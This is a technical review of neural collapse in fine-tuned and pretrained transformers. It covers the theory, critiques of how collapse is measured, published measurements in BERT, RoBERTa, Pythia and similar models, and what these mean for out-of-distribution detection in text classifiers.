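Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that, for some transformers, every optimal set of weights comes close to neural collapse if the network is deep enough. An optimal set minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

The proof relies on the fact that each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the network can spread one large change over many small steps. To multiply a number by $e^a$, for example, each of $L$ layers can multiply it by roughly $1 + a/L$. The penalty is then $L(a/L)^2 = a^2/L$, which vanishes as the network gets deeper. A very deep network can therefore move its training vectors anywhere with almost no penalty, and the collapsed arrangement minimises the rest of the loss. The distance from perfect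 collapse falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so halving it takes about four times as many layers.

The theorem assumes classes of equal size and a single correct label for each text. The second condition rules out next-token pretraining, where the same context can have many continuations. The main version also simplifies the step that transforms each vector on its own, using one weight matrix per layer. Standard transformers use two, and for them the proof requires the penalty on all but the last layer to weaken with depth. The theorem also describes the best possible weights, which a few passes of fine-tuning from a pretrained model may not reach. Súkeník and colleagues found that collapse increased with depth in small transformers trained on images and IMDB film reviews, but they made 5,000 passes through the data.

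Collapse also depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several optimisers in about 3,900 training runs on image classifiers in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. AdamW, a common choice for fine-tuning transformers, did not produce full collapse. In one comparison, it still cut the measure of within-class spread by 97%, almost as much as the related optimiser Adam, but it cut the mismatch between the head's weights and the class means by only 45%, against 80% with Adam. In a model trained with AdamW, collapse should therefore still affect Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the spread, but there is less theoretical support for NCI, which depends on the match between the head and the means.

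Their proof covers a simplified form of AdamW. Full collapse requires the head's weight vectors to add up to zero, but they show that the sum settles at a non-zero value when there are more than two classes. For a two-class sentiment model, the limit in their formula is zero, so the proof doesn't rule out full collapse.

New texts also spread more widely than training texts. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that image classifiers collapsed on their training images but not on test images. They argue that complete collapse on test data is unachievable, because if every new input landed exactly on the mean of its correct class, even a network trained on ten examples would classify as well as any classifier could. In their experiments, larger training sets led to more collapse on test images and less on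 training images.

This difference causes false alarms. Suppose $s$ is 0.1 for training texts but 0.3 for new texts of the same classes. Along a single direction, a threshold that accepts 95% of the training texts lies 0.196 from the mean, and about half of the new familiar texts fall beyond it. Setting the threshold on held-out texts moves it to 0.588 and brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%. The signal is also weaker when measured against the held-out spread. For an OOD text with $d = 1$, the ratio is about 11 instead of 100. Detection therefore depends on the spread of new familiar text, which may shrink far less than the training spread.

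### Where unfamiliar text can land

Under collapse, the training data vary only within the $K-1$ dimensions that the centred class means span. These are the class directions.

A two-class sentiment model has only one class direction, a line from negative to positive. At exact collapse, every training text sits at one of two points on this line. A review's position on the line can show how favourable it is, but cannot also show that it is about a book instead of a film. BERT's hidden state has 767 other dimensions in which the book review could differ from film reviews, but the classification loss does not reward the network for separating them there. A classifier for 150 intents has up to 149 class directions, so an unsupported request has many more ways to differ from the known ones.

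The table shows which scores would rate a text as less familiar than ID text if its representation fell in each of three places in a nearly collapsed network. In the last column, the representation is a class mean plus a shift that is perpendicular to all class directions and large relative to $s$. Lengths and angles are measured from the overall mean.

| Score | On a class mean | At the overall mean | Off the class directions |
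|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, energy | no | yes | no |
| Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance | no | yes | yes |
| Residual | no | no | yes |
| NECO | no | undefined | yes |
| Vector length | no | yes | no |

No score can detect a text that lands on a class mean. Softmax confidence and energy miss the shift in the last column because, under collapse, the head's weights lie entirely within the class directions. Vector length misses it because the shift makes the vector longer, and longer vectors count as more familiar. In the transformers that Súkeník and colleagues analyse, length cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar text because a final normalisation step gives every vector the same length.

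Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, prove a result about the last column. They scale vectors to length one and compute the variance of each vector's squared distances to all the class means. A familiar vector is close to one mean and about equally far from the rest, so its variance is high. When the means form a simplex ETF, this variance is proportional to the square of the NECO ratio. If ID vectors lie within the class directions, an OOD vector has a lower variance when it lies partly or wholly outside those directions and the same variance otherwise.

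OOD vectors may not leave the class directions. *BootOOD* (2025) lists a strong assumption of this kind, about the angles between ID and OOD vectors, as a weakness of many existing methods. The assumption has some support for image classifiers. Kim and Yoon found that OOD vectors had a smaller share within the class directions, on average, in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many dimensions as classes. But on ImageNet, the variance alone had an average AUROC of only 0.60, and adding it to a version of Mahalanobis distance raised that score's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886.

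### Whether training discards the domain

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on a single domain removes the information a detector needs to recognise other domains. They state this in terms of mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$ and is zero when the two are independent. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

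- An input consists of domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, which are independent of each other.
- All training data come from one domain, and the class features alone determine the label $y$.
- The representation $z$ keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label.
- Training minimises the information-bottleneck loss $I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y)$, which penalises all information about the input except what helps with the label.

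Under these assumptions, $I(x_d;z) = 0$. The second term is the same for every representation that keeps all the label information, so only the total information in $z$ can vary. That total is smallest when $z$ contains only label information. Keeping anything about the domain would increase the loss without improving the predictions.

The assumption about the loss is the most doubtful. Ordinary classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which does not explicitly penalise extra information, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may compress only partly. For partial compression, they use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of information. For example, if a hidden state contains 0.1 bits about which of two equally common sources a text came from, any detector that uses it must be wrong at least 31% of the time.

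The theorem also applies only to the training distribution. A network can ignore every domain feature that varies within its training data and still respond to one that is absent from that data.

Yang and colleagues' experiments support a weaker claim than their theorem. They compared vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, before and after fine-tuning on single-domain datasets such as satellite images and tissue samples. With a kNN score, fine-tuning lowered average AUROC on images from other domains from 0.996 to 0.910, but raised it on held-out classes from the same domain from 0.651 to 0.758. If fine-tuning had removed all domain information, AUROC on other domains would have dropped to 0.5, but Mahalanobis distance still reached 0.934. They did not measure mutual information directly, and they note that a poor detection score could also mean that the detector uses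 the available information poorly.

Yang and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026). They assume that ID and OOD vectors look alike within the class directions and that both have only small components outside them. They show that the two groups must then have similar kNN scores, and also similar Mahalanobis distances if shrinkage is strong enough.

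Their derivation of this kind of insensitivity from training covers only a linear model. Suppose an input is $x = ya + n$, where $y$ is 1 or -1, $a$ is a fixed class direction, and $n$ is variation that cannot help to predict the label. With a penalty on the weights, the best model ignores everything perpendicular to $a$. A shift in such a direction leaves the representation unchanged, so $d$ is exactly zero, even for shifts that never occurred in training. For deep networks this remains a conjecture, and their own measurements suggest that the insensitivity is incomplete. On the six most collapsed of their eight image datasets, the part of the vector outside the class directions was longer for OOD inputs than for ID inputs in 28 of 30 data splits.

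Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee good detection either. The 2025 experiments included a dataset of rock photographs with very varied classes, and the features of the network trained on it kept far more directions than there were classes. Yet Mahalanobis distance had a false positive rate of 44.2% when the familiar images were rocks, compared with 12.5% for colon tissue and 3.8% for kidney tissue, two datasets with severe collapse. One possible explanation is the ratio, since varied classes have a large $s$. Another is that the rock dataset has only about 1,600 training images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 dimensions.

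A more direct test is to tighten the clusters during training. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training term that pulls each vector towards its class mean. Classification accuracy improved, but average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small, and the test used only one image dataset and a detector trained on examples from one of the three OOD sources.

### Predictions for text

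Apart from the runs on IMDB reviews by Súkeník and colleagues, all these experiments used images. The arguments nevertheless lead to predictions that experiments on text can test:

1. New familiar texts should lie farther from their class means than training texts do, and the relative gap should widen as fine-tuning continues. Thresholds based on training texts should then cause more false alarms.
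2. Fine-tuning should help most with unseen classes when there are many known classes, because the network then keeps more directions in which a new class can differ. This is a conjecture, since no theorem determines where an unseen class lands.
3. For domain shift, pretrained features should do better than fine-tuned features. The difference should be largest for classifiers with few classes and training data from one source, such as a film-review sentiment model.
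4. If fine-tuning erases domain information from the last layer, no score computed from that layer can detect domain shift. If it only shrinks the relevant directions, Mahalanobis distance and residuals should still work where softmax confidence fails.
5. Vector length should be a weak signal in transformers that normalise their final hidden states.

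## Measurements of collapse in fine-tuned text classifiers

Fine-tuning sorts the hidden states of a text classifier into clear clusters, but the available measurements do not show full neural collapse. Most of them come from three studies of BERT and RoBERTa. The studies measured different quantities, so comparing their results requires checking which variation each measure counts and whether angles are taken from the origin or from the overall mean.

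### Spread within classes

The usual measure of within-class spread, $\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, counts only variation in the directions along which the class means differ, because $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is zero in all others. For two classes of equal size it reduces to $2s^2/D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the class means and $s$ is the standard deviation of each class's texts along the line joining the means.

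A second measure, class-distance normalised variance (CDNV), counts variation in every direction. For two classes it is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the average squared distance of class $k$'s texts from their mean. With more classes, researchers average it over all pairs.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the texts in each of two classes have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 directions, and the class means are 10 apart. The first measure is 0.02, which suggests a nearly collapsed network. CDNV is 7.68 because it also counts variation in the other 767 directions, which residual scores use to detect unfamiliar text.

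Neither measure has a value at which collapse begins. Zhao and colleagues point out that in realistic training the measures level off slightly above zero, so no strict test can establish that collapse has occurred. In their comparison of Adam and AdamW, the within-class measure ended at 0.04 and 0.20. Kim and Yoon note that the geometric trends appear well before full collapse. It is therefore more useful to ask how far a text classifier has moved toward collapse than whether it has collapsed.

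### Angles between class means

Collapse also requires the class means to become equally long and equally spread. A common check compares the average cosine between all pairs of means with the ideal value of $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that this check gives almost no information once the means have been centred by subtracting the overall mean.

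The proof takes one line. Write $m_k = \mu_k - \mu_G$ for the centred means, which add up to zero. Then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k m_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \|m_k\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} m_j\cdot m_k.$$

If all the centred means have length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$ and the second is $K(K-1)r^2$ times the average cosine. The average cosine must then be $-1/(K-1)$, however the means are arranged.

With four classes, for example, the ideal arrangement is a regular tetrahedron, in which every cosine is $-1/3$. If the means of classes 1 and 2 instead share one point and those of classes 3 and 4 share the opposite point, two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of $-1$, so the average is still $-1/3$. The standard deviation of the cosines distinguishes the two arrangements, since it is 0 for the tetrahedron and 0.94 for the other. With two classes of equal size there is nothing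 to test, because the centred means always point in opposite directions.

Abrahao used the identity to retract some simplex ETF claims from an earlier version of the work on language models. Abrahao recommends looking at the spread of the cosines, the lengths of the means, and the share of total variance between classes. That share has no units, so it can be compared across models with hidden states of different sizes. It is only about 3% in the two-class example above.

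The two studies that report angles for text classifiers did not centre the means, so the identity does not apply to their figures directly. But the same expansion shows what an uncentred average does measure. If the class means have equal length $L$ and an average cosine of $\bar c$, then

$$\frac{\|\mu_G\|^2}{L^2} = \frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar c}{K}.$$

The average cosine therefore depends only on how far the overall mean lies from the origin, not on whether the classes are evenly spread. It equals $-1/(K-1)$ when the mean is at the origin.

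### Intent classifiers

Podolskiy and colleagues measured the class means of RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on three sets of requests to voice assistants and chatbots. They compared the model with a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older design that slides small filters along the text. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Data | Model | Cosine between class means | Length of class means | Cosine of a text with its class mean |
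|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | RoBERTa | 0 ± 0.08 | 19.75 ± 0.23 | 0.96 |
| CLINC150 | CNN | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 23.07 ± 1.38 | 0.92 |
| ROSTD | RoBERTa | -0.05 ± 0.13 | 18.09 ± 0.36 | 0.95 |
| ROSTD | CNN | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 19.12 ± 1.11 | 0.96 |
| SNIPS | RoBERTa | -0.16 ± 0.12 | 18.57 ± 0.64 | 0.98 |
| SNIPS | CNN | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 18.29 ± 1.08 | 0.99 |

RoBERTa appears close to a simplex ETF. The ideal cosine between class means is -0.007 for the 150 intents of CLINC150 and -0.09 for the 12 of ROSTD. SNIPS has seven intents, but Podolskiy and colleagues withheld some as unfamiliar text and kept about 75% of the data. The ideal is -0.25 if five intents remained and -0.20 if six did. RoBERTa's average cosines are slightly above the ideal on all three datasets, while the CNN's are far above it. Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that the class means are mutually orthogonal in the transformer but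 not in the CNN.

The formula for uncentred means gives a less striking interpretation, which is that the two averages differ because the CNN's vectors share a large common component that centring would remove. On CLINC150, the CNN's overall mean is about 60% as long as its class means, while RoBERTa's is about 8% as long.

The standard deviations are more informative. In 768 dimensions, the cosines between randomly chosen directions average zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. The cosines between RoBERTa's 150 class means have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the means are less evenly spread than random directions. One plausible reason is that related intents stay close together. Podolskiy and colleagues found, for instance, that the model accepted a request to read a friend's text message, although the only related intent it was trained on was for sending one.

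A shared component also shrinks the differences between cosines. Dividing the standard deviation by $1-\bar c$ roughly corrects for this. The result is 0.08 for RoBERTa and 0.17 for the CNN on CLINC150, and about 0.12 for both on ROSTD. On SNIPS it is 0.10 for RoBERTa and 0.02 for the CNN, so the CNN's angles were closer to those of a simplex ETF. RoBERTa's advantage therefore seems limited to tasks with many classes, although the SNIPS figures cover only one choice of withheld intents.

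The lengths of RoBERTa's class means vary by 1.2% on CLINC150, 2.0% on ROSTD and 3.4% on SNIPS, compared with about 6% for the CNN. Much of this similarity in length may come from the transformer's design rather than from neural collapse, which also makes class means equally long. If every text's vector has the same length $R$, the length of a class mean equals $R$ times the average cosine between the class's texts and that mean. Normalisation keeps the lengths of RoBERTa's vectors similar, so its class means will have similar lengths whenever the classes are about equally tight. Convolutional classifiers usually lack this normalisation step.

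The last column of the table gives the clearest evidence of clustering. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, while the class means are about 90 degrees apart. For vectors of equal length, an angle of $\theta_w$ between texts and their class mean and an angle of $\theta_b$ between class means give

$$\text{CDNV} \approx \frac{\tan^2\theta_w}{2\,(1-\cos\theta_b)}.$$

On CLINC150 this is about 0.04 for RoBERTa and 0.14 for the CNN. On SNIPS both are between 0.01 and 0.02. These classes are well separated, but a typical vector at an angle of 16 degrees to its class mean has a perpendicular component 28% as long as the vector itself. The table also does not distinguish training texts from new texts, and new texts usually cluster less tightly.

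### Topics, sentiment and news

Uppaal and colleagues measured RoBERTa before fine-tuning and after each of ten epochs (passes through the training data), which shows how much of the clustering was already present before training. They used the opening marker's vector, taken before the classification head's extra layer. The datasets were 20 Newsgroups (20 discussion topics), IMDB film reviews (two classes) and a set of news categories.

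The table gives their average angles for ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns are calculated from those angles, and the final column uses the formula above.

| Data | Stage | Between class means | Text to class mean | Ratio of angles | CDNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | pretrained | 1.5° | 4.3° | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1 epoch | 91.0° | 19.6° | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 10 epochs | 92.2° | 14.3° | 0.15 | 0.03 |
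| IMDB | pretrained | 0.6° | 6.1° | 9.5 | 91 |
| IMDB | 1 epoch | 87.0° | 21.8° | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| IMDB | 10 epochs | 130.3° | 14.3° | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| News categories | pretrained | 3.1° | 9.2° | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| News categories | 1 epoch | 88.7° | 33.9° | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| News categories | 10 epochs | 92.0° | 23.6° | 0.26 | 0.09 |

In the first epoch, texts of the same class move apart, but the classes move apart much more. On 20 Newsgroups, the angle between a text and its class mean grows from 4.3 to 19.6 degrees, while the angle between class means grows from 1.5 to 91 degrees. The ratio of the first angle to the second therefore falls from 2.9 to 0.22, so the clusters become tighter only relative to the distance between them. In later epochs they also tighten in absolute terms, but on all three datasets the texts of each class are still more spread out after ten epochs than in the pretrained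 model.

Collapse shrinks the spread $s$ in the ratio $d^2/s^2$ behind Mahalanobis distance, but fine-tuning a pretrained model increases the overall spread, at least when measured as an angle. The signal from an unfamiliar text then grows only if its deviation $d$ increases by a larger factor than $s$. But these angles combine all directions, and $s$ may still shrink in some of them.

The jump from 1.5 to 91 degrees also exaggerates how much the arrangement of the classes changed. Pretrained vectors share a large component, so measured from the origin they point in nearly the same direction. Fine-tuning removes most of that component. Measured from the overall mean, the pretrained class means would already be about 93 degrees apart on average if they were all equally far from it. The fall in CDNV from 8.2 to 0.06 is better evidence of clustering, because a component that all texts share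 has little effect on CDNV.

Comparisons with the ideal angles have the same problem. For 20 classes the ideal is 93 degrees, and the measured 91 or 92 degrees mainly indicates that the overall mean lies near the origin. For two classes, as in IMDB, the ideal is 180 degrees, and the centred means of two equally sized classes are always that far apart. The 87 degrees measured after one epoch therefore doesn't show a failure to reach the ideal. The measured angles imply only that the overall mean is about 73% as long as the class means after one epoch and 42% after ten.

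These figures are approximate. A second table in the paper gives 89.8 and 24.3 degrees for 20 Newsgroups after one epoch, at the same classification accuracy, and the two tables differ by a similar amount for news categories after one epoch. The ten-epoch rows come from the second table. Nearly all the results also come from a single training run. The main pattern still holds, because the tables differ by only a few degrees and the changes from the pretrained model are much larger.

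Uppaal and colleagues also trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which explicitly pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other texts away. On IMDB, this run came much closer to collapse than the others. After ten epochs, the class means were 168 degrees apart and the texts were only 4.2 degrees from their class mean, giving a CDNV of about 0.001. This is the only case in which the texts ended up closer to their class mean than in the pretrained model. On 20 Newsgroups, the same loss left texts 15.6 degrees from their class mean, slightly farther than ordinary fine-tuning did. The two runs differed in the number of classes and in temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the loss separates the most similar texts of different classes.

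Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to complete the collapse, partly because weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights during training, has so little effect. Zhao and colleagues found that image classifiers needed weight decay to approach collapse in training runs of realistic length. Uppaal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01. If decay acts on the weights directly, as in AdamW, each step shrinks them by the product of these two numbers, or one part in ten million. Ten epochs on 20 Newsgroups take about 28,000 steps at four texts per step, so decay shrinks the weights by less than 0.3% in total.

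### Toxic comments and inference

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for neural collapse in BERT directly and did not find it. They wanted to explain why retraining only the classification head on held-out data can improve accuracy for under-represented groups. They first hypothesised that collapse on the training data biases the original head towards the largest groups, which would require collapse to happen within a normal training run.

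They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT to identify toxic online comments in CivilComments and, in MultiNLI, to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained for more than three times the standard number of steps and repeated each experiment three times. The within-class measure fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, without approaching zero. At the end of training, its values on training and held-out texts were within a factor of ten of each other.

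Hill and colleagues measured a different object from the one that clustered strongly in RoBERTa, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They list 168,960 numbers per text for CivilComments and 98,304 for MultiNLI, which are exactly 220 × 768 and 128 × 768. The measurement therefore apparently covered the hidden states of every token position, joined into one vector. A standard BERT classifier passes only the opening marker's vector to the head. The last layer's output at the other positions doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't directly push it to collapse. This measure could therefore have stayed well above zero even if the marker's vector had collapsed completely.

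Hill and colleagues found no collapse in image classifiers either. For one common design, they list 100,352 numbers per image, which equals 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. The classifier normally averages over those positions before the head, so the image results have the same limitation.

The researchers also had to estimate the measure because these vectors are so large. An exact calculation for CivilComments would have needed 425 gigabytes of memory. They instead multiplied the matrices by random vectors, three for each estimate on text, and argued that the error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With two classes, however, the matrix $\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ acts in only one direction, regardless of the vectors' length. An estimate from three random vectors then has a standard error of at least about 80% of the true value, and averaging over three training runs reduces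 this to nearly 50%. This noise could hide a moderate decline, but not a fall of 97% or more, like those that Zhao and colleagues recorded in image classifiers, because the error shrinks along with the value.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that BERT's final layer as a whole does not collapse in normal fine-tuning, but weak evidence about the single vector that most detectors use. It is more relevant to detectors that average over all tokens, since their vectors include positions that the loss does not constrain. The similar values on training and held-out texts also suggest that new familiar texts are not spread out vastly more than training texts at this stage of training. But a gap of up to tenfold in the measure would make a threshold based on training texts unreliable.

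Few measurements of the pooled vector exist for the other tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MultiNLI. There seem to be none for classifiers trained with LoRA, a common method that keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA restricts how each weight matrix can change, which might preserve more of the pretrained geometry, but it can still move class means apart. Measuring the spread of the centred means before and after LoRA training would show which effect is stronger.

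### Words as classes

Some studies of collapse in language models use classes other than task labels. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats each word as a class, made up of the hidden states from which the model should predict that word. Using a list of 425 gendered words, it compares BERT with three versions that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias.

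Their within-class measure is CDNV. For gendered words, it fell from 0.97 to 0.79 with one debiasing method, but rose from 2.43 to 3.01 with another and from 2.36 to 2.51 with the third. BERT's starting value differs because each comparison used a different collection of text. Over the whole vocabulary, BERT's values ranged from 0.34 to 1.31. All these figures are well above the 0.02 to 0.09 calculated for RoBERTa's task classes after ten epochs, so word classes overlap far more than topics or sentiments do in a fine-tuned classifier.

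Of the four standard properties, only the match between the output weights and the class means improved with all three methods. Xu and colleagues measured this match by the standard deviation, across words, of the cosine between each word's weight vector and its centred mean. For gendered words it fell from 0.096 to 0.070 with the first method and from about 0.06 to 0.056 with the other two. A low value means that the match is about equally good for every word, but the match may still be poor. If every cosine were 0.2, for example, the standard deviation would be zero. The title's "collapsed" therefore refers to a more uniform match, as the hidden states for each word did not consistently move closer together.

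Xu and colleagues list three conditions for neural collapse that language data tend to violate. Training should bring the loss close to zero, the classes should be balanced and cleanly labelled, and the classes should not outnumber the dimensions of the hidden state. Many text classifiers, such as those for CLINC150's intents, meet the last two conditions at least roughly. Word prediction violates all three because the next word is ambiguous, some words are far more frequent than others, and BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 entries far exceeds its number of dimensions.

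## Measurements of collapse in next-token models

A next-token language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Its output head has one weight vector $w_c$ for each token $c$, and the label of a hidden state $h$ is the token that actually comes next. For example, when "time" follows "Once upon a", the hidden state after "a" belongs to the class "time".

An older approach groups hidden states by the word they represent rather than by the next word. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that, on average, a single fixed vector could explain no more than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states across contexts in any layer of BERT or GPT-2. Grouping by the next token might give tighter classes, because training rewards the model for separating those classes.

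### Why the conditions for collapse fail

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, made the first systematic measurements of neural collapse in next-token prediction. They used TinyStories, a set of 2.1 million children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even with these simple texts, next-token prediction is far from meeting the conditions for collapse.

The widest model in the study has 1,024 dimensions, which allows a simplex ETF of at most 1,025 class means, but the stories contain 29,233 different tokens. The number of examples per token averages 16,000, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

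Ambiguity is a more basic obstacle. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. The model computes the same hidden state each time, so one vector belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of the other continuations, and it cannot lie on all of their means at once. The loss at this position cannot approach zero either, because it averages at least 0.56 (in natural-log units) even if the model predicts the correct probabilities. Finally, developers usually train language models for only a few passes through the data and stop long before any late phase in which collapse might appear.

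Perfect training on ambiguous text should lead to a different geometry. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, analysed an idealised model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. As training continues, contexts that allow the same set of next tokens come to point in the same direction, even if the probabilities differ. The probabilities remain in a separate part of the vector, where

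$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

for any two tokens $a$ and $b$ that can follow. A small transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens came close to this pattern. In this theory, the natural classes are sets of possible next tokens, and grouping hidden states by the one token that happened to follow splits them up.

### Models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan trained models with 30 combinations of width (64 to 1,024 dimensions) and depth (1 to 12 layers), for 1, 3 or 10 epochs and with weak or strong weight decay. The models had between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters. Within-class spread fell as models grew, more with width than with depth. It also fell over about the first six epochs of training. Stronger weight decay also brought the models closer to collapse. Models with less within-class spread predicted new stories better.

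Model size could explain that last result, because larger models both predict better and look more collapsed. Wu and Papyan therefore compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. The table shows how each property changed with model size and how much of the variation in validation loss among the 21 copies it accounted for.

| Property | In larger models | Share of variation ($R^2$) | p-value |
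|---|---|---|---|
| Low spread within classes | improves | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Class means equally long | improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Class means at equal angles | worsens | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Class means evenly spread over a sphere | improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Head's weights match class means | no clear trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Match equally good for every token | improves with width | 0.00 | 0.98 |
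| Head agrees with nearest class mean | improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

With seven tests, a strict p-value threshold for each is about 0.007, and the result for within-class spread does not meet it, so the evidence that tighter classes go with better prediction at a fixed model size is weak. There is stronger evidence that prediction is better when the class means are evenly spread and when the head agrees with the nearest class mean. Even spread is a looser requirement than a simplex ETF, and it can be met when there are many more classes than dimensions.

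The measure of within-class spread has a further problem. It is a variant of CDNV that divides by the fourth power of the distance between class means instead of the square:

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}{2\,\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^4}.$$

If every vector doubles in length, the measure's numerator grows fourfold and its denominator sixteenfold, so the measure falls by three quarters even though the arrangement is unchanged. Wu and Papyan's class means grew longer with width and training, so part of the reported fall may be due to length alone.

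Abrahao found this error in an earlier version of the 2026 work on language models. With the same variant, the measured improvement from the smallest to the largest model in one family was 145-fold, and Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to the difference in width. Under standard CDNV, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. At least part of the TinyStories result is probably real, because agreement between the head and the nearest mean also improved, and lengthening every vector does not change which mean is nearest. Computing standard CDNV for the same models would show how much of the fall in spread is real.

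### Where the variance lies

Abrahao avoids the problem by measuring shares of variance, which have no units. The study covers 14 pretrained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from three families: GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Each model read Wikipedia articles, and Abrahao grouped the hidden states of its next-to-last layer by next token. An algorithm then sorted the token means into ten broad categories, which partly match parts of speech. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

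$$\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{context within a token}} + \underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2}_{\text{token within a category}} + \underbrace{\sum_k N_k\,\|m_k-\mu_G\|^2}_{\text{category}}.$$

$n_c$ is the number of positions whose next token is $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the average squared distance of their hidden states from the token's mean $\mu_c$. Category $k$ has mean $m_k$ and $N_k$ positions, and $k(c)$ is the category of token $c$.

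Suppose each category mean lies at distance 1 from the overall mean, each token mean at distance 1 from its category mean, and each hidden state at distance 3 from its token mean. The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 9, or 9%, 9% and 82% of their total. The smallest Pythia model has almost exactly this split.

| Model | Context within a token | Token within a category | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
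| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, differences in context between occurrences of the same token account for 79% to 91% of the variance, and differences between categories account for 4% to 12%. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a line. Standard CDNV between the ten categories ranges from 2.6 to 9.9, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 for RoBERTa's task classes after ten epochs of fine-tuning.

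The shares show no consistent trend with model size. They also changed little when Abrahao raised the number of tokens from about 500 to more than 24,000, or used another collection of text. The choice of ten categories affects only the split between the two smaller parts, since the first part does not depend on categories. Instruction-tuned models and models above 6.9 billion parameters remain unmeasured, and today's leading systems may differ.

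### The information floor

Abrahao also proves that some of this variance cannot disappear. Take a category with only two tokens, such as "is" and "was". Let $q(h)$ be the probability of "is" given that one of the two comes next, and $\bar q$ its average over contexts. The information $I$ that context provides about the choice is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of $q(h)$ from $\bar q$, a measure of how far the probabilities move from their average. If $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors and has length at most $R$, the average squared distance $D$ of the category's hidden states from their mean satisfies

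$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Context can provide information only if $q$ varies, and the variance of $q$ is at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$.
2. The model computes $q$ by applying an S-shaped function to $u\cdot h$ plus a constant. The slope of this function is never more than 1/4, so the variance of $u\cdot h$ is at least 16 times that of $q$.
3. The variance of $u\cdot h$ is at most $R^2D$, so $D$ must be large enough to allow it.

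For example, suppose half of the contexts make "is" 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely. Then $\bar q$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 0.37, so with $R=1$ the floor is 1.47, while the actual variance of $u\cdot h$ is 4.83. If context made no difference to the choice, $I$ and the floor would be zero.

Across 286 pairs of tokens in real models, the variance of $u\cdot h$ was always above the floor, as the proof guarantees, but the median was 21 times the floor. For categories of more than two tokens, the floor is a conjecture. Abrahao expects it to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens, which would make it useless as a numerical estimate.

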